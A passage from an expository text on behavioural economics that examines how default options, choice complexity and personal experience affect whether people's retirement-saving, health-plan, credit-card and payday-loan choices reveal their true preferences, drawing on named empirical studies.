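One remedy is to have no default. Carroll and colleagues call this an active decision, and found a large financial services company that had used one without meaning to. Until November 1997, its new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. Although the company did not punish people who ignored the form and quietly treated silence as a refusal, only 5% failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and the personnel department sent reminders.

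The company then replaced the form with a telephone number for anyone who wanted to enrol, which made staying out the default. Three months after hire, 69% of employees who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later, who had to opt in. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

The rules changed in other ways too. Under the old system, anyone who turned the plan down had to wait until January for another chance, which may have pushed some people to enrol at once. But the wait should not have mattered after the first year, and the later group took thirty months to reach the enrolment rate that the earlier group had at three months.

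According to Beshears and colleagues, enrolment under active decisions falls between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. An analyst who treats everyone enrolled as a willing saver and everyone else as unwilling to save will therefore be wrong about many people outside an opt-in plan and a smaller number inside an opt-out plan.

On average, employees who had to choose a savings rate by a deadline immediately chose about the same rate that similar employees under the opt-in system took up to thirty months to reach. This suggests that the deadline did not make them choose carelessly. Two of the methods proposed in the 2008 paper for recovering normative preferences, active decisions and choices after long experience, therefore give much the same answer here.

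An active choice can still be a bad one if people don't understand their options. Carroll and colleagues recommend active decisions for savings rates, which they think workers understand fairly well, but prefer a default for choosing funds. In their formal model, forcing a choice works best when workers procrastinate badly and need very different savings rates. When workers procrastinate only a little and need similar rates, a default in the middle of the range works better.

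### What happens after the first year

Later research has found that defaults have much less effect on long-run saving than the enrolment figures suggest. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), whose writers include three of the four researchers behind the 2008 paper, studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. On average, the policies raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. A calculation based on the methods of the early studies would have given 2.6%.

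One reason for the difference is that workers who had to opt in gradually caught up. Many employees also left before they could keep all of their employer's match, and those who left withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. The automatic increases were less popular than earlier research had suggested. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. These workers were much more likely to reject a default than the people in Medicare.

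In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 US plans and a British survey, and likewise found that automatic enrolment had a large effect after 12 months and a modest one after 36. In Choukhmane's model, a switching cost of about $250 is enough to explain why people stay with the default. Earlier models needed a cost of thousands of dollars because they implied that workers lose a lot by staying out of a plan. The loss is smaller if a worker can make up for contributing nothing now by contributing more later.

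The original enrolment gap may partly reflect procrastination by workers who later catch up. But some of them may have had good reason to wait, for example because they expected to leave before they could keep the employer's match. For them, staying out in the first year was no mistake, or only a small one. We can therefore infer from a large default effect that many people are passive, but not how much they lose by it.

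The withdrawals are just as ambiguous. They may mean that automatic enrolment signed up people who would rather have had the money, or that people gave in to temptation when they changed jobs. Some withdrawals were themselves passive, since the law lets employers cash out a departing worker's balance below $1,000 unless the worker gives other instructions.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

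Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose a way to recover some preferences from data that defaults have distorted. Their method doesn't require an analyst to see the same person under two defaults, or to know why people are passive. It relies on four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option is better for a person.
- The people who face one default are similar to those who face the other, as they would be under random assignment.
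- Anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option.
- Nobody defies the default by taking an option only when it is not the default.

Suppose 80% of people hold option A when A is the default, and 30% hold it when B is the default. Those 30% went against the default, so they would take A either way. Likewise, the 20% who take B when A is the default would take B either way. The remaining 50% follow the default.

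| | A is the default | B is the default | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | A | A | 30% |
| Always take B | B | B | 20% |
| Follow the default | A | B | 50% |

Half of the people choose consistently, and 60% of them, or 30 ÷ (30 + 20), prefer A. The data don't show what the other half, the followers, prefer. If a share *q* of the followers prefers A, then 30% + 50% × *q* of the whole population does. This ranges from 30%, if every follower prefers B, to 80%, if every follower prefers A.

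We can infer much less from the data if we don't assume that nobody defies the default. As many as 20% of people might then choose A only when B is the default, and B only when A is the default. The share of the population that prefers A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a health care and insurance company where 49.1% of employees enrolled in the 401(k) plan under an opt-in rule and 85.9% under an opt-out rule. They estimate that 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and that 77.7% of this group preferred to enrol. Across the whole workforce, between 49.1% and 85.9% preferred to enrol. The same arithmetic would work for a privacy setting on an online platform.

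The method corrects only for the effect of the default. If present bias makes a worker refuse to enrol under either rule, the method counts her as preferring not to save. The third assumption is false for her, but the enrolment data would not reveal this.

### Why active choosers may differ from the rest

Goldin and Reck warn against assuming that the followers want what the consistent choosers want, an assumption that would put the population share in the example at 60%. Their reason is that whatever makes people choose actively may also be related to what they prefer. For example, people with more education may be both less sensitive to defaults and keener to save.

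The strength of people's preferences can also matter. Suppose those who prefer A care a lot, while those who prefer B care only slightly. The first group will go to the trouble of opting out, but many in the second group won't, so the followers will mostly be people who prefer B. If only 20% of the followers prefer A, the share of the population that prefers A is 30% + 50% × 0.2, or 40%. Most people would then prefer B, although most consistent choosers prefer A.

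At the health care and insurance company, in groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers wanted to enrol. This suggests that the followers were less keen on the plan than the consistent choosers were. Goldin and Reck tried to correct for this difference by comparing employees of the same age, sex, race and income, and estimated that about 71% of the followers preferred to enrol. When they instead used a model in which people opt out if they have enough at stake, the estimate fell to 56%. Both figures are majorities, but they differ only because of the assumptions about why people are passive.

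Analysts could get better evidence by changing how easy it is to opt out. Suppose that with a simpler form, the figures in the example change, so that 70% hold A when A is the default and 35% when B is. Now 35% always take A and 30% always take B. This means 15% of the population have gone from followers to consistent choosers, and only a third of them prefer A. That would be direct evidence that at least some of the followers lean towards B, provided that the form made choosing easier without changing what anyone wanted.

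The Medicare findings suggest that this problem is less serious in some settings. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the variation in attention to passing events and one-third to lasting differences between people. To the extent that chance determines who pays attention, active choosers resemble a random sample of everyone, so it is safer to generalise from their choices.

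### Accepting a default because it suits

Suppose a new employee keeps the default of 3% because she has decided it is the right rate while she pays off a loan. Her payroll record will look the same as that of a colleague who never thought about the rate. An analyst who discards every passive choice will therefore discard her considered preference too.

In the example with options A and B, 80% of people hold A when it is the default, and three-eighths of them would choose it even if B were the default. Their choice is sound evidence of what they prefer under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, but the analyst can't identify them. Some of the others may also prefer A, but not strongly enough to switch to it from B.

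The marker is therefore more useful for weighing choices than for sorting them into good and bad. A choice against the default deserves more weight than a choice in line with it, because inertia cannot explain it. To judge whether a particular person wants her default savings rate, an analyst could ask whether she knows what it is and knows that she can change it. If her employer later moves everyone from a 3% default to 6% and she goes back to 3%, she probably wanted 3%.

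### Which default is best for workers

An employer must either set a default or force a choice, even without knowing what each worker wants. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) calculates which default would be best for workers under several theories of why people stay with defaults. It uses Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which does not rank two options when a person's sound choices between them conflict.

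In the simplest theory, a worker compares the gain from moving to her ideal savings rate with the effort of opting out of the default. Other theories multiply that effort by a weight that depends on the frame. Suppose opting out would gain a worker $150 but take effort equivalent to losing $100. If she decides in advance, she opts out. If she has to act today, present bias may double the perceived loss to $200, so she keeps the default. The theory doesn't determine which decision better reflects her interests. Carroll and colleagues favor the decision made in advance, but Bernheim and his co-authors count both, since people may appreciate an experience properly only when they are having it.

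This disagreement has little effect on which default is best. Workers who opt out tend to be those who find it easy, so the weight given to their effort hardly changes the total. Under theories based on present bias or inattention, the best default is usually the highest contribution that the employer will match, since many workers want that rate. Choosing the default that the fewest workers opt out of is a good rule of thumb. When the match is generous, a default of zero can cost workers 2% of their earnings or more.

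The answer changes if the default works as an anchor, shifting workers' own idea of a good rate towards it. Their choices under different defaults then conflict so much that the analyst can conclude little from them. Bernheim and colleagues suggest judging the results by what workers would choose without an anchor. By that standard, workers do about equally well under any default, and because higher contributions cost employers and the government money, the best default for society is zero. Their data seemed to support this theory, but not strongly enough to settle the matter.

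In these models, workers are more likely to opt out when they have more to gain, but the Medicare study found that beneficiaries hardly responded to what they stood to lose. If employees behave the same way, an employer could choose a default that very few of them leave even though it costs many of them a great deal.

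## Complexity

People tend to put off hard problems, so complexity is one reason they stay with defaults. Beshears and colleagues think it affects choices in three ways. It delays them, because people have to solve the problem before they benefit. It makes people less likely to choose options that are harder to understand. It also adds noise, meaning errors that differ from person to person, so some people who pick a complicated option have misjudged its value.

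An analyst has to allow for each of these differently. A worker who has not joined a savings plan may want to save but find the decision daunting. An unpopular fund may suit many investors who can't follow its description. People who overrate a complicated product will be overrepresented among its buyers, since those who underrate it don't buy.

### Long menus and simpler enrolment

At the end of 2005, U.S. investors could choose from 8,454 mutual funds. The average workplace plan offered only 14 investment options, but workers could typically split their money among them in any proportions and contribute any share of their pay up to 15% or 20%.

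In research that Beshears and colleagues review, every ten additional funds on a plan's menu were associated with a participation rate 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points lower and a share of money in stocks 3.3 percentage points lower. Employers choose their menus, so companies that offer more funds may also differ in other ways that affect saving. But in an experiment, people were also more likely to choose a simple, risk-free investment over a complicated, risky one when they had more options.

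Two companies simplified enrolment by letting workers who had not joined the plan accept one pre-selected savings rate and mix of investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although all the old choices remained available. Going by the figures above, an employer would have to drop at least 50 funds to gain 10 points, and the average plan had only 14. The number of funds therefore seems to be a small part of what makes enrolling difficult. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some workers may have joined because they took the pre-selected combination as advice.

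### Measuring complexity

To avoid circular reasoning, an analyst needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on knowing which choices were wrong.

The simplest measure of complexity is a count of options, steps or possible outcomes. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) defines a lottery's complexity by its number of outcomes. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment found that a model in which people draw on a set of rules of thumb best described most of the participants. Anyone can make such a count before a choice is made, but it can miss most of what makes the choice difficult. Choosing among fifty savings accounts is easy if they differ only in their interest rate. At the two companies above, enrolling became easier although the number of options had not fallen.

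Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, study errors in a task that has a right answer. They showed people pairs of lotteries and paid a fixed bonus to those who correctly picked the one with the higher expected value, which is the average payout weighted by probability. A wrong answer in this task is an error whatever the person's tastes. Enke and Shubatt used 2,220 such problems to find which features of a pair predict errors, and combined those features into an index. An analyst can calculate the index for a new pair without knowing what anyone chose.

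Errors are more common when the two lotteries have similar expected values, when the payouts are large, and when the lotteries have many outcomes or involve losses. But the best predictor by far is what Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. This is the average gap between the two lotteries' outcomes, lined up from worst to best, minus the difference in expected value.

Take a lottery with an equal chance of paying $20 or nothing, which is worth $10 on average:

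| Alternative | Expected value | Gap between worst outcomes | Gap between best outcomes | Average gap | Excess dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of $18 or nothing | $9 | $0 | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| $9 for certain | $9 | $9 | $11 | $10 | $9 |

The lottery is worth $1 more than either alternative. The choice between it and the first is easy because the lottery is never worse and sometimes better. People comparing it with the second have to weigh a 50% chance of being $9 worse off against a 50% chance of being $11 better off.

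To apply the index to ordinary choices, Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes it hard to see which lottery has the higher expected value also makes it hard for people to see which one they prefer. This doesn't require people to be indifferent to risk. Enke and Shubatt tested the index on a million decisions across 11,000 problems. When people faced the same problem twice, they were more likely to choose differently the second time if the index was high, with a correlation of 0.56 across problems. The rate of these reversals and the rate at which people chose the lottery with the lower expected value were both 35 to 39 percentage points higher for very complex problems than for very simple ones.

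The index still involves some judgement about what counts as a mistake. Enke and Shubatt count it as an error to give a probability more or less weight than it warrants, but others might call that an attitude to risk. The index also covers only lotteries. An analyst building one for pension funds would need a comparable task with a right answer, such as finding the fund with the lowest fees.

Enke and Shubatt's results also cast some doubt on whether people avoid complicated options as such. Suppose 90% of people choose a lottery over a slightly smaller certain sum when the comparison is easy. If a harder version makes their choices noisier, the share moves towards 50%, perhaps to 60%, and people seem to dislike either risk or complexity. But if the certain sum is the better option, noise might raise the lottery's share from 10% to 40%, and the same people seem to like risk or complexity.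 Enke and Shubatt found overwhelming evidence of this kind of noise. They accept that some people may really dislike complexity, but an analyst can't infer this from the low popularity of one complicated option.

### Health plans that cost more in every case

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a bonus for the right answer, so researchers look for choices that seem wrong on almost any view of what people want. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose two health plans differ only in that the first costs $600 more a year and has a $500 lower deductible (the amount patients pay before their insurance contributes). Choosing the first plan leaves someone who needs no care $600 worse off, and someone with very high medical bills $100 worse off even after saving $500 on the deductible.

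Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) reported on a firm whose employees chose from a large menu of health plans. According to Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, a single insurer offered all the plans, which differed only in four financial characteristics. The employees therefore had no reason to prefer one plan for its doctors or reputation. Even so, 55% chose a dominated plan. Employees who were older, female, on lower incomes or in worse health were more likely to do so.

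An analyst who calls these choices mistakes has to assume that the employees cared only about how much they would pay in total, not when or how they would pay it. This assumption is modest, but it could be false for some employees. An employee who could never find $1,000 at short notice might be glad to pay more in small amounts through the year. Another might assume that a more expensive plan must be better. Only the second has a false belief about what she is buying, but their plan choices look the same, so the analyst would have to ask them what they thought they were getting.

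The study doesn't show that the length of the menu caused the errors. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor looked at American firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, and estimated that the high-deductible plan dominates the other at roughly half of them. A worker who doesn't know how to weigh a premium against a deductible can choose the worse plan even when there are only two.

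### Medicare drug plans

Medicare's drug plans differ in quality as well as cost, which makes it harder to say one is worse than another. People whose incomes are too high for a free plan have to choose one themselves. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) report in *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture* that the average new enrollee had 50 plans to choose from between 2006 and 2010. The average enrollee could have saved $341 a year by switching to the cheapest plan, a quarter of what they were spending on premiums and drugs.

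Some of this money may have bought better service or more protection against a bad year, and most enrollees say they are satisfied with their plans. But when researchers asked 406 enrollees in Wisconsin how much they could save by switching, most underestimated the amount. Sending people a letter showing their own potential savings raised the share who switched plans by 11.5 percentage points.

In 2011 the economists Abaluck and Gruber tested whether these choices were rational by estimating how much weight people give to each feature of a plan. A rational enrollee would give a dollar of premium the same weight as a dollar of expected drug costs, since both leave her a dollar poorer. She would care about a deductible only because it affects how much she can expect to pay and how uncertain that amount is. But people gave far more weight to premiums than to expected drug costs, and they cared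 about deductibles and similar details beyond their effect on expected costs and risk.

The test depends on the formula being right about everything else, including what people value and how they predict their own drug costs. In *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?* (2015), Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers showed that a model of people without biases could explain the same choices. According to Keane and colleagues, the three also counted the people who had picked a dominated plan, a test that needs no particular formula. In 2006, 75% of enrollees chose a dominated plan if we assume they cared only about premiums, drug costs and risk, but only 20% did if they may also have cared about which company sold the plan.

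Most of the apparent mistakes therefore depend on whether liking a brand counts as a legitimate preference. There are reasons to count it, since some insurers may dispute fewer claims or answer the phone faster. But the longer the list of things people may care about, the less likely a plan is to be worse than another on all of them. Someone who chose at random, or who gave absurd weight to a trivial feature, would often pass a test that counts only such plans as mistakes. Neither 75% nor 20% measures how many people chose badly. The disagreement is about what people ought to value, and in their reply Abaluck and Gruber rechecked their results under different assumptions about this.

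For their 2016 study, Ketcham and colleagues added a test of understanding. They linked Medicare's records to survey data on whether people knew that drug costs vary from plan to plan. They called an enrolment choice "suspect", a term from Bernheim and Rangel, if the person did not know this or if the choice did not make sense for someone with consistent preferences who would rather pay less and avoid risk. When someone else had made the decision or helped with it, they tested that person's knowledge instead.

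By this standard, 42% of choices were suspect. The share ranged from 17% to 48% when the researchers combined the two tests in other ways. People can fail one test and pass the other, since some understand the market but choose a dominated plan, and others choose a plan that looks sensible but misunderstand the market. People who made suspect choices tended to be older and less educated, and were more likely to have dementia. Taken at face value, their choices would mean they enjoy risk and care less about price than other people do.

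The knowledge question is the stronger of the two tests because its answer doesn't depend on tastes, but it is very basic. A person who knows that costs vary may not know how much they vary for the drugs she takes.

Ketcham and colleagues then assumed that people who make suspect choices want the same things as similar people who make informed ones. "Similar" here means alike in income, education, age, drug use and a few other respects. This gave them an estimate of what the suspect group would have preferred, which they used to simulate three reforms:

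- Limiting each insurer to two plans would leave at least two-thirds of people worse off, because their tastes and needs vary and no plan is a poor match for everyone.
- Personalised information would help at least three-quarters of people or leave them unaffected.
- Moving people to their cheapest plan would help more than 80% if leaving it took no effort, but average opt-out costs of $65 to $198 would wipe out the gains.

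An analyst who concluded from the suspect choices that the menu was too long would therefore have recommended the reform that harms most people.

Keane and colleagues estimate the probability that each person belongs to a "rational" type, for whom every dollar of cost counts the same, or to a "confused" type. They attribute some of the variation in choices that their model can't predict to taste, namely the part associated with particular brands, and treat the rest as error. Economists usually attribute all of it to tastes that the data don't record, which implies that people have a reason for whatever they pick and that removing options can only hurt them.

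On this basis, the average loss from poor choices is small. It is larger for people with dementia or depression, but those estimates are the least secure, because Keane and colleagues assume that confused people would enjoy the same plans as rational ones. They point out that an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease might make someone more anxious to avoid risk. Such a person could have good reason to pay for cover that a healthy person would not want.

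### Averaging over many people

If complexity mostly adds noise, an analyst might recover what people want by averaging their choices, a method Beshears and colleagues call aggregated preferences. Suppose a group of workers would all do best to save 8% of their pay, but by mistake half save 5% and the other half save 11%. The average of their choices is still 8%.

Averaging doesn't remove a shared error, such as workers' misplaced faith in their employer's stock. Similarly, when 55% of employees choose dominated health plans, following the majority would mean recommending a dominated plan.

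Even errors that are equally likely in both directions may not cancel. Suppose the right amount of employer stock is zero, and that half of workers overestimate it by 10% of their savings while the other half underestimate it by as much. The first half will hold 10%. The second half can't hold a negative amount, so they hold none, and the average is 5%. Beshears and colleagues mention this as another possible explanation of why workers hold so much of the stock.

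Enke and Shubatt's results show a related problem with choices between two options. When noise lowers the share choosing a lottery from 90% to 60%, most people still choose the better option, but an analyst who takes 60% as the share who prefer the lottery will be badly wrong.

An average also hides differences between people. If half of a workforce should save 4% and the other half 12%, the average of 8% suits nobody. Beshears and colleagues therefore think it would be wrong to make everyone follow the average, though it may be useful as a default or as information about what other people do.

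An analyst can't tell from the choices alone whether the errors lean in one direction, and so whether averaging is safe. Evidence about beliefs can help. Surveys uncovered the misconception about employer stock, for example, without requiring an assumption about how much of it anyone should own. If the workers had been wrong in both directions about equally often, their average holding would be a more reliable guide to what they wanted.

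### Decisions with distant consequences

A decision with few options can still be complex if its consequences are far in the future. Someone deciding at 25 how much to save has to consider that she might lose her job, fall ill, divorce or go bankrupt over the next forty years.

Health costs are one of the more predictable parts of planning for old age. In 2006, US government forecasters projected that the country's health spending would grow by 7.2% a year and double between 2005 and 2015. Many households probably didn't know this, so a household's low saving has at least two possible explanations. The household may know what is coming and still prefer to spend the money now, or it may care a great deal about its old age but expect health care to cost much less than it will.

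Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, warn that choice data can reveal only a limited amount about people's biases, so economists who rely on such data have to keep their models of error simple. An economist whose model leaves out mistaken forecasts will attribute all of a low savings rate to impatience. It would be better to ask people what they expect health care to cost and then tell them the official projection. If a woman then raises her savings rate, her old rate partly reflected a bad forecast. If she doesn't, impatience becomes the more likely explanation, although she may have misjudged something else about the next forty years.

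## Limited personal experience

Beshears and colleagues argue that people who get little or no prompt feedback on their mistakes are unlikely to learn what is in their interest. A child who burns his mouth on hot food waits before the next bite, and video renters learn to return their films on time after paying a late fee. But someone who misjudges at 25 how much money she will need at 65 may not find out for forty years.

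The marker therefore depends on how often people make a choice and how soon they see the result. A 50-year-old worker has received hundreds of payslips, but she couldn't learn from them whether she was saving the right amount. She could look at how retirees are managing, but each generation faces different financial circumstances. People also respond far more to their own experiences than to other people's.

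### Late fees on credit cards

Credit cards give quick feedback, because a fee appears on the next statement. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, followed about 128,000 accounts at a large US bank from 2002 to 2004. They estimated what share of accounts would pay each type of fee in a given month as the accounts aged, holding spending and other circumstances constant:

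| Type of fee | New accounts | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the credit limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

New credit card holders paid about $14 a month in fees, roughly four times as much as holders with four years' experience. Beshears and colleagues, using an earlier version of this research, report that paying a fee cut the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. In the 2013 version, the reduction is about 40% for late fees.

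Agarwal and colleagues found that people who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early, which suggests that they regarded the fee as a mistake. New holders who thought $30 was a fair price for the convenience of settling a bill late would have no reason to behave differently after paying it.

The researchers also checked whether late fees fell because people open new cards when they are short of money. Credit scores showed no trend as accounts aged, and late fees fell just as steeply among holders who had more than half their credit unused. The decline was much the same among accounts that stayed active for all three years, so it did not come from careless holders leaving. Busy months could explain late payments, but they could explain the sharp drop afterwards only if they alternated with unusually quiet ones. Learning is the most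 plausible explanation, although the researchers had no data on what holders knew and call their findings "suggestive correlations".

Holders also forget the fees they have paid. Paying a fee makes them more careful, but this effect fades by 10% to 20% a month and is almost gone after a year. Someone who has been a holder for four years may therefore be less careful than a newer holder who paid a fee last month.

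Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, found a similar decline in late fees in Britain, where every card offers automatic payment. The entire decline came from people who set up automatic payments, often just after a late fee. Their chance of a late fee fell from about 18% a month to almost zero. Among people who had paid a late fee but continued to pay by hand, the chance of another stayed at about 20% a month.

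On average, those who kept paying by hand did not seem short of money. They repaid more each month than the people who switched, and used less of their credit limit. It is hard to believe they wanted to pay £12 and damage their credit records, though their settled behaviour, taken at face value, implies that they did. They may have misjudged how well they would remember to pay. In experiments by Bronchetti, Magenheim and colleagues, people seemed to misjudge how much effort it took to pay attention, and experience with feedback did not necessarily correct this.

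People who switched to automatic payments evidently had not wanted to pay late. However, about 60% of automatic payments covered only the minimum due. Someone who set one up to avoid fees may then stop looking at her balance and pay more interest. Her later repayments are passive choices, so they are poor evidence of how much debt she wants, even though she is experienced.

### Employer stock after Enron

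At the end of 2000, current and former employees of the energy company Enron had $2.1 billion in its retirement plan, 62% of it in Enron stock. A year later the company was bankrupt, and thousands of people lost their jobs and much of their savings at the same time. Employees of WorldCom and Global Crossing suffered similar losses.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005), in *Are Empowerment and Education Enough?*, examined whether workers at other companies cut their holdings of their own employer's stock after Enron collapsed. The *New York Times* ran 1,364 stories mentioning Enron in six months, yet the share of balances in employer stock fell by at most 2 percentage points, from 36%. Workers in Texas reacted no more than workers elsewhere, and even those in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, showed no sign of having learned from the collapse.

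National figures look more encouraging. According to CNN Money's *401(k)s, post-Enron* (2006), employer stock fell from 19% of all 401(k) money in 2001 to 15% at the end of 2004. But the share of companies offering it also fell, from 55% in 2001 to 43% in 2005, so some of the decline may reflect employers' decisions.

Since people rarely change their retirement investments, the weak response could be due to inertia rather than a failure to learn. Surveys of workers' beliefs help separate the two. The survey in which workers rated employer stock as safer than a diversified fund had much the same result after Enron as before. Workers apparently had not changed their minds about the risk, and the effort of rearranging an account does not easily explain that.

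Workers' own experience may even have misled them. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that workers put more of their contributions into employer stock after it has done well, although their allocations do not predict its later returns. A worker whose employer's stock has risen for ten years has had plenty of feedback, but she has not learned from it what happens if the company fails.

Some of the attachment may be loyalty. In another survey, however, 20% of workers said they would prefer $1,000 in employer stock that they could not sell before age 50 to $1,000 that they could invest as they liked, even though they could have used the unrestricted money to buy the same stock. Loyalty alone does not explain that answer, unless they wanted to stop themselves from selling.

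### Payday borrowers' forecasts

A payday loan is a small loan that typically comes due on the borrower's next payday and costs about $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. Critics say borrowers don't foresee how often they will need another. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked 1,205 customers of an Indiana lender in early 2019 how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks, then checked the state's lending records.

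Customers put their chance of borrowing again at 70% on average, and 74% of those in the control group did so. Customers who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points. More experienced customers were right on average. The 103 experts consulted for the study had expected the average borrower to underestimate the chance by 30 points.

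The comparison is between different people, so the frequent borrowers might always have been better forecasters. Allcott and colleagues think this is unlikely. In their model, people who foresee their future borrowing borrow less often, so good forecasters should be less common among frequent borrowers. If so, the comparison understates how much people learn.

Experienced customers predicted their future borrowing more accurately mostly because they expected to borrow more, not because they borrowed less. They know what usually follows a loan, so an analyst has one less reason to exclude their choices from the welfare-relevant domain. Whether they want to keep borrowing is a separate question that also involves self-control.

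Lessons from past payday borrowing did not carry over to a new situation. The researchers offered some customers $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. Customers predicted that the offer would reduce their chance of borrowing to about 50%, but about 70% of those who received it borrowed. Experienced customers predicted this no more accurately than inexperienced ones. An analyst should therefore ask how much experience a person has with the particular choice and its terms, not with borrowing in general.

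### Asymptotic choice and discovered preferences

The 2008 paper's asymptotic choice method gives more weight to what people do after long experience, so it relies on people learning from practice. For credit cards, it treats the fees that experienced cardholders pay as better evidence of what people want than the fees that new cardholders pay. For savings plans, it gives extra weight to the choices of long-serving employees.

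The idea draws on Charles Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which set out the discovered preference hypothesis. Plott held that people have coherent preferences but have to discover them in three stages. In the first, the task is unfamiliar and their choices are erratic. In the second, practice has made their choices systematic, but they still don't fully understand the situation. In the third, with enough practice and good enough incentives, their choices become stable and rational.

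The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when their behaviour did not show it, and used psychology only to explain the exceptions. Kahneman compared this to studying optical illusions while treating accurate vision as self-explanatory (Sugden, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*). People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the error helps explain how they judge distances. Similarly, we need to know how people make a choice before we can say whether practice will improve it.

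Experiments only partly support the hypothesis. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, found that repeated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices seen in the coffee mug experiment. But it did not remove preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another yet put a lower price on the one they chose. Both anomalies should fade if practice uncovers a single coherent ranking.

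Even the narrowing gap has two possible explanations. Traders may be learning to act on preferences they already had, or they may be adjusting their valuations towards the prices they see. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden set out to separate the two. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found that price cues with no useful information shifted people's valuations. The effect persisted to varying degrees, and further trading sometimes strengthened it.

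### Why long experience can mislead

People can also stop learning too early, because trying something new means giving up something they already know they like. A woman who expects to hate oysters may never order them. After thirty years her choices will be stable, but they will reflect only what she expected. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), choices eventually settle, though not always on what a person would like best. People are less likely to learn about goods that are rare, expensive, sold only in large quantities or unappealing at first. People who are poor, impatient or averse to risk also learn less.

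*Preference discovery* (2025) assigned each participant values for fictitious goods, so the researchers could identify mistakes without guessing at anyone's tastes. Participants learned most, but not all, of their preferences. They tried fewer new goods over time and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. An analyst therefore can't assume that someone whose choices have become stable has finished learning what she prefers.

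Long-standing customers are also unrepresentative, because those who disliked the product have left. Gym members who renew an annual contract go about 27% more often in their second year, and Agarwal and colleagues note that this figure reflects both learning and selection. Some members may have learned to use the gym better, while those who had little use for it did not renew. Following the same people over time avoids comparing new customers with those who stayed, but the preferences of those who stayed may still differ from those of the people who left.

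Experience can change what people want as well as reveal it. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste, and both from forming a habit, which can change motivation without changing preferences. A student who hates coffee at 18 may love it at 30. If she acquired the taste through years of drinking it, her choice at 30 doesn't show that she was mistaken at 18. Smokers are a harder case for asymptotic choice because they have ample practice, yet 70% of American smokers say they want to quit.

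Beshears and colleagues limit their claim to "stationary" environments, where conditions stay much the same. An employee with thirty years' service may have learned to save under pension rules that no longer apply. Recent events can also outweigh a longer record. In research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, more households bought flood insurance in the year after a local flood, and take-up then returned to its old level over about eight years. If the risk had not changed, at least some of these households were misjudging it before the flood or after it, and an analyst can't tell which from the households' experience alone.

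### Separating learning from changed tastes

Learning changes a person's beliefs about what an option will bring, whereas a change in tastes may lead her to value the same consequences differently. To distinguish the two, researchers can ask people what they expect before they gain experience and again afterwards. Suppose a new cardholder expects to pay one late fee a year, pays six, and then sets up automatic payments. Her wrong forecast is evidence that she learned. If she had expected six fees and accepted them, but later became more careful, a change in her tastes or circumstances would be more likely.

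Another test is to give newcomers the information without the experience. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse in which first-time payday borrowers borrowed less after learning about fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing. They had not had time to form a habit, so the result suggests that some had misunderstood what the loans would involve. The evidence is stronger if informed newcomers choose as experienced people do.

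Researchers can also randomly assign people different early experiences. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the groups should come to make similar choices once everyone has had the chance to try the same things. If the groups still differ, as they sometimes did after seeing different price cues, their experiences may have shaped what they want, or they may have more to learn. Taking the experience away is less informative because a break may weaken a habit, but it also weakens the memory of something like a late fee. A reminder of the fee could help distinguish the two, since it should restore people's caution if they had only forgotten.

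Most people make some choices only once, such as when to retire, so an analyst cannot observe how they would choose after long practice. The analyst can still test what they understand, for example by asking a worker before she retires what monthly income she expects from her savings. If she expects $3,000 but will receive $1,500, her chosen retirement date is poor evidence of when she wants to stop working.

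## Marketing by third parties

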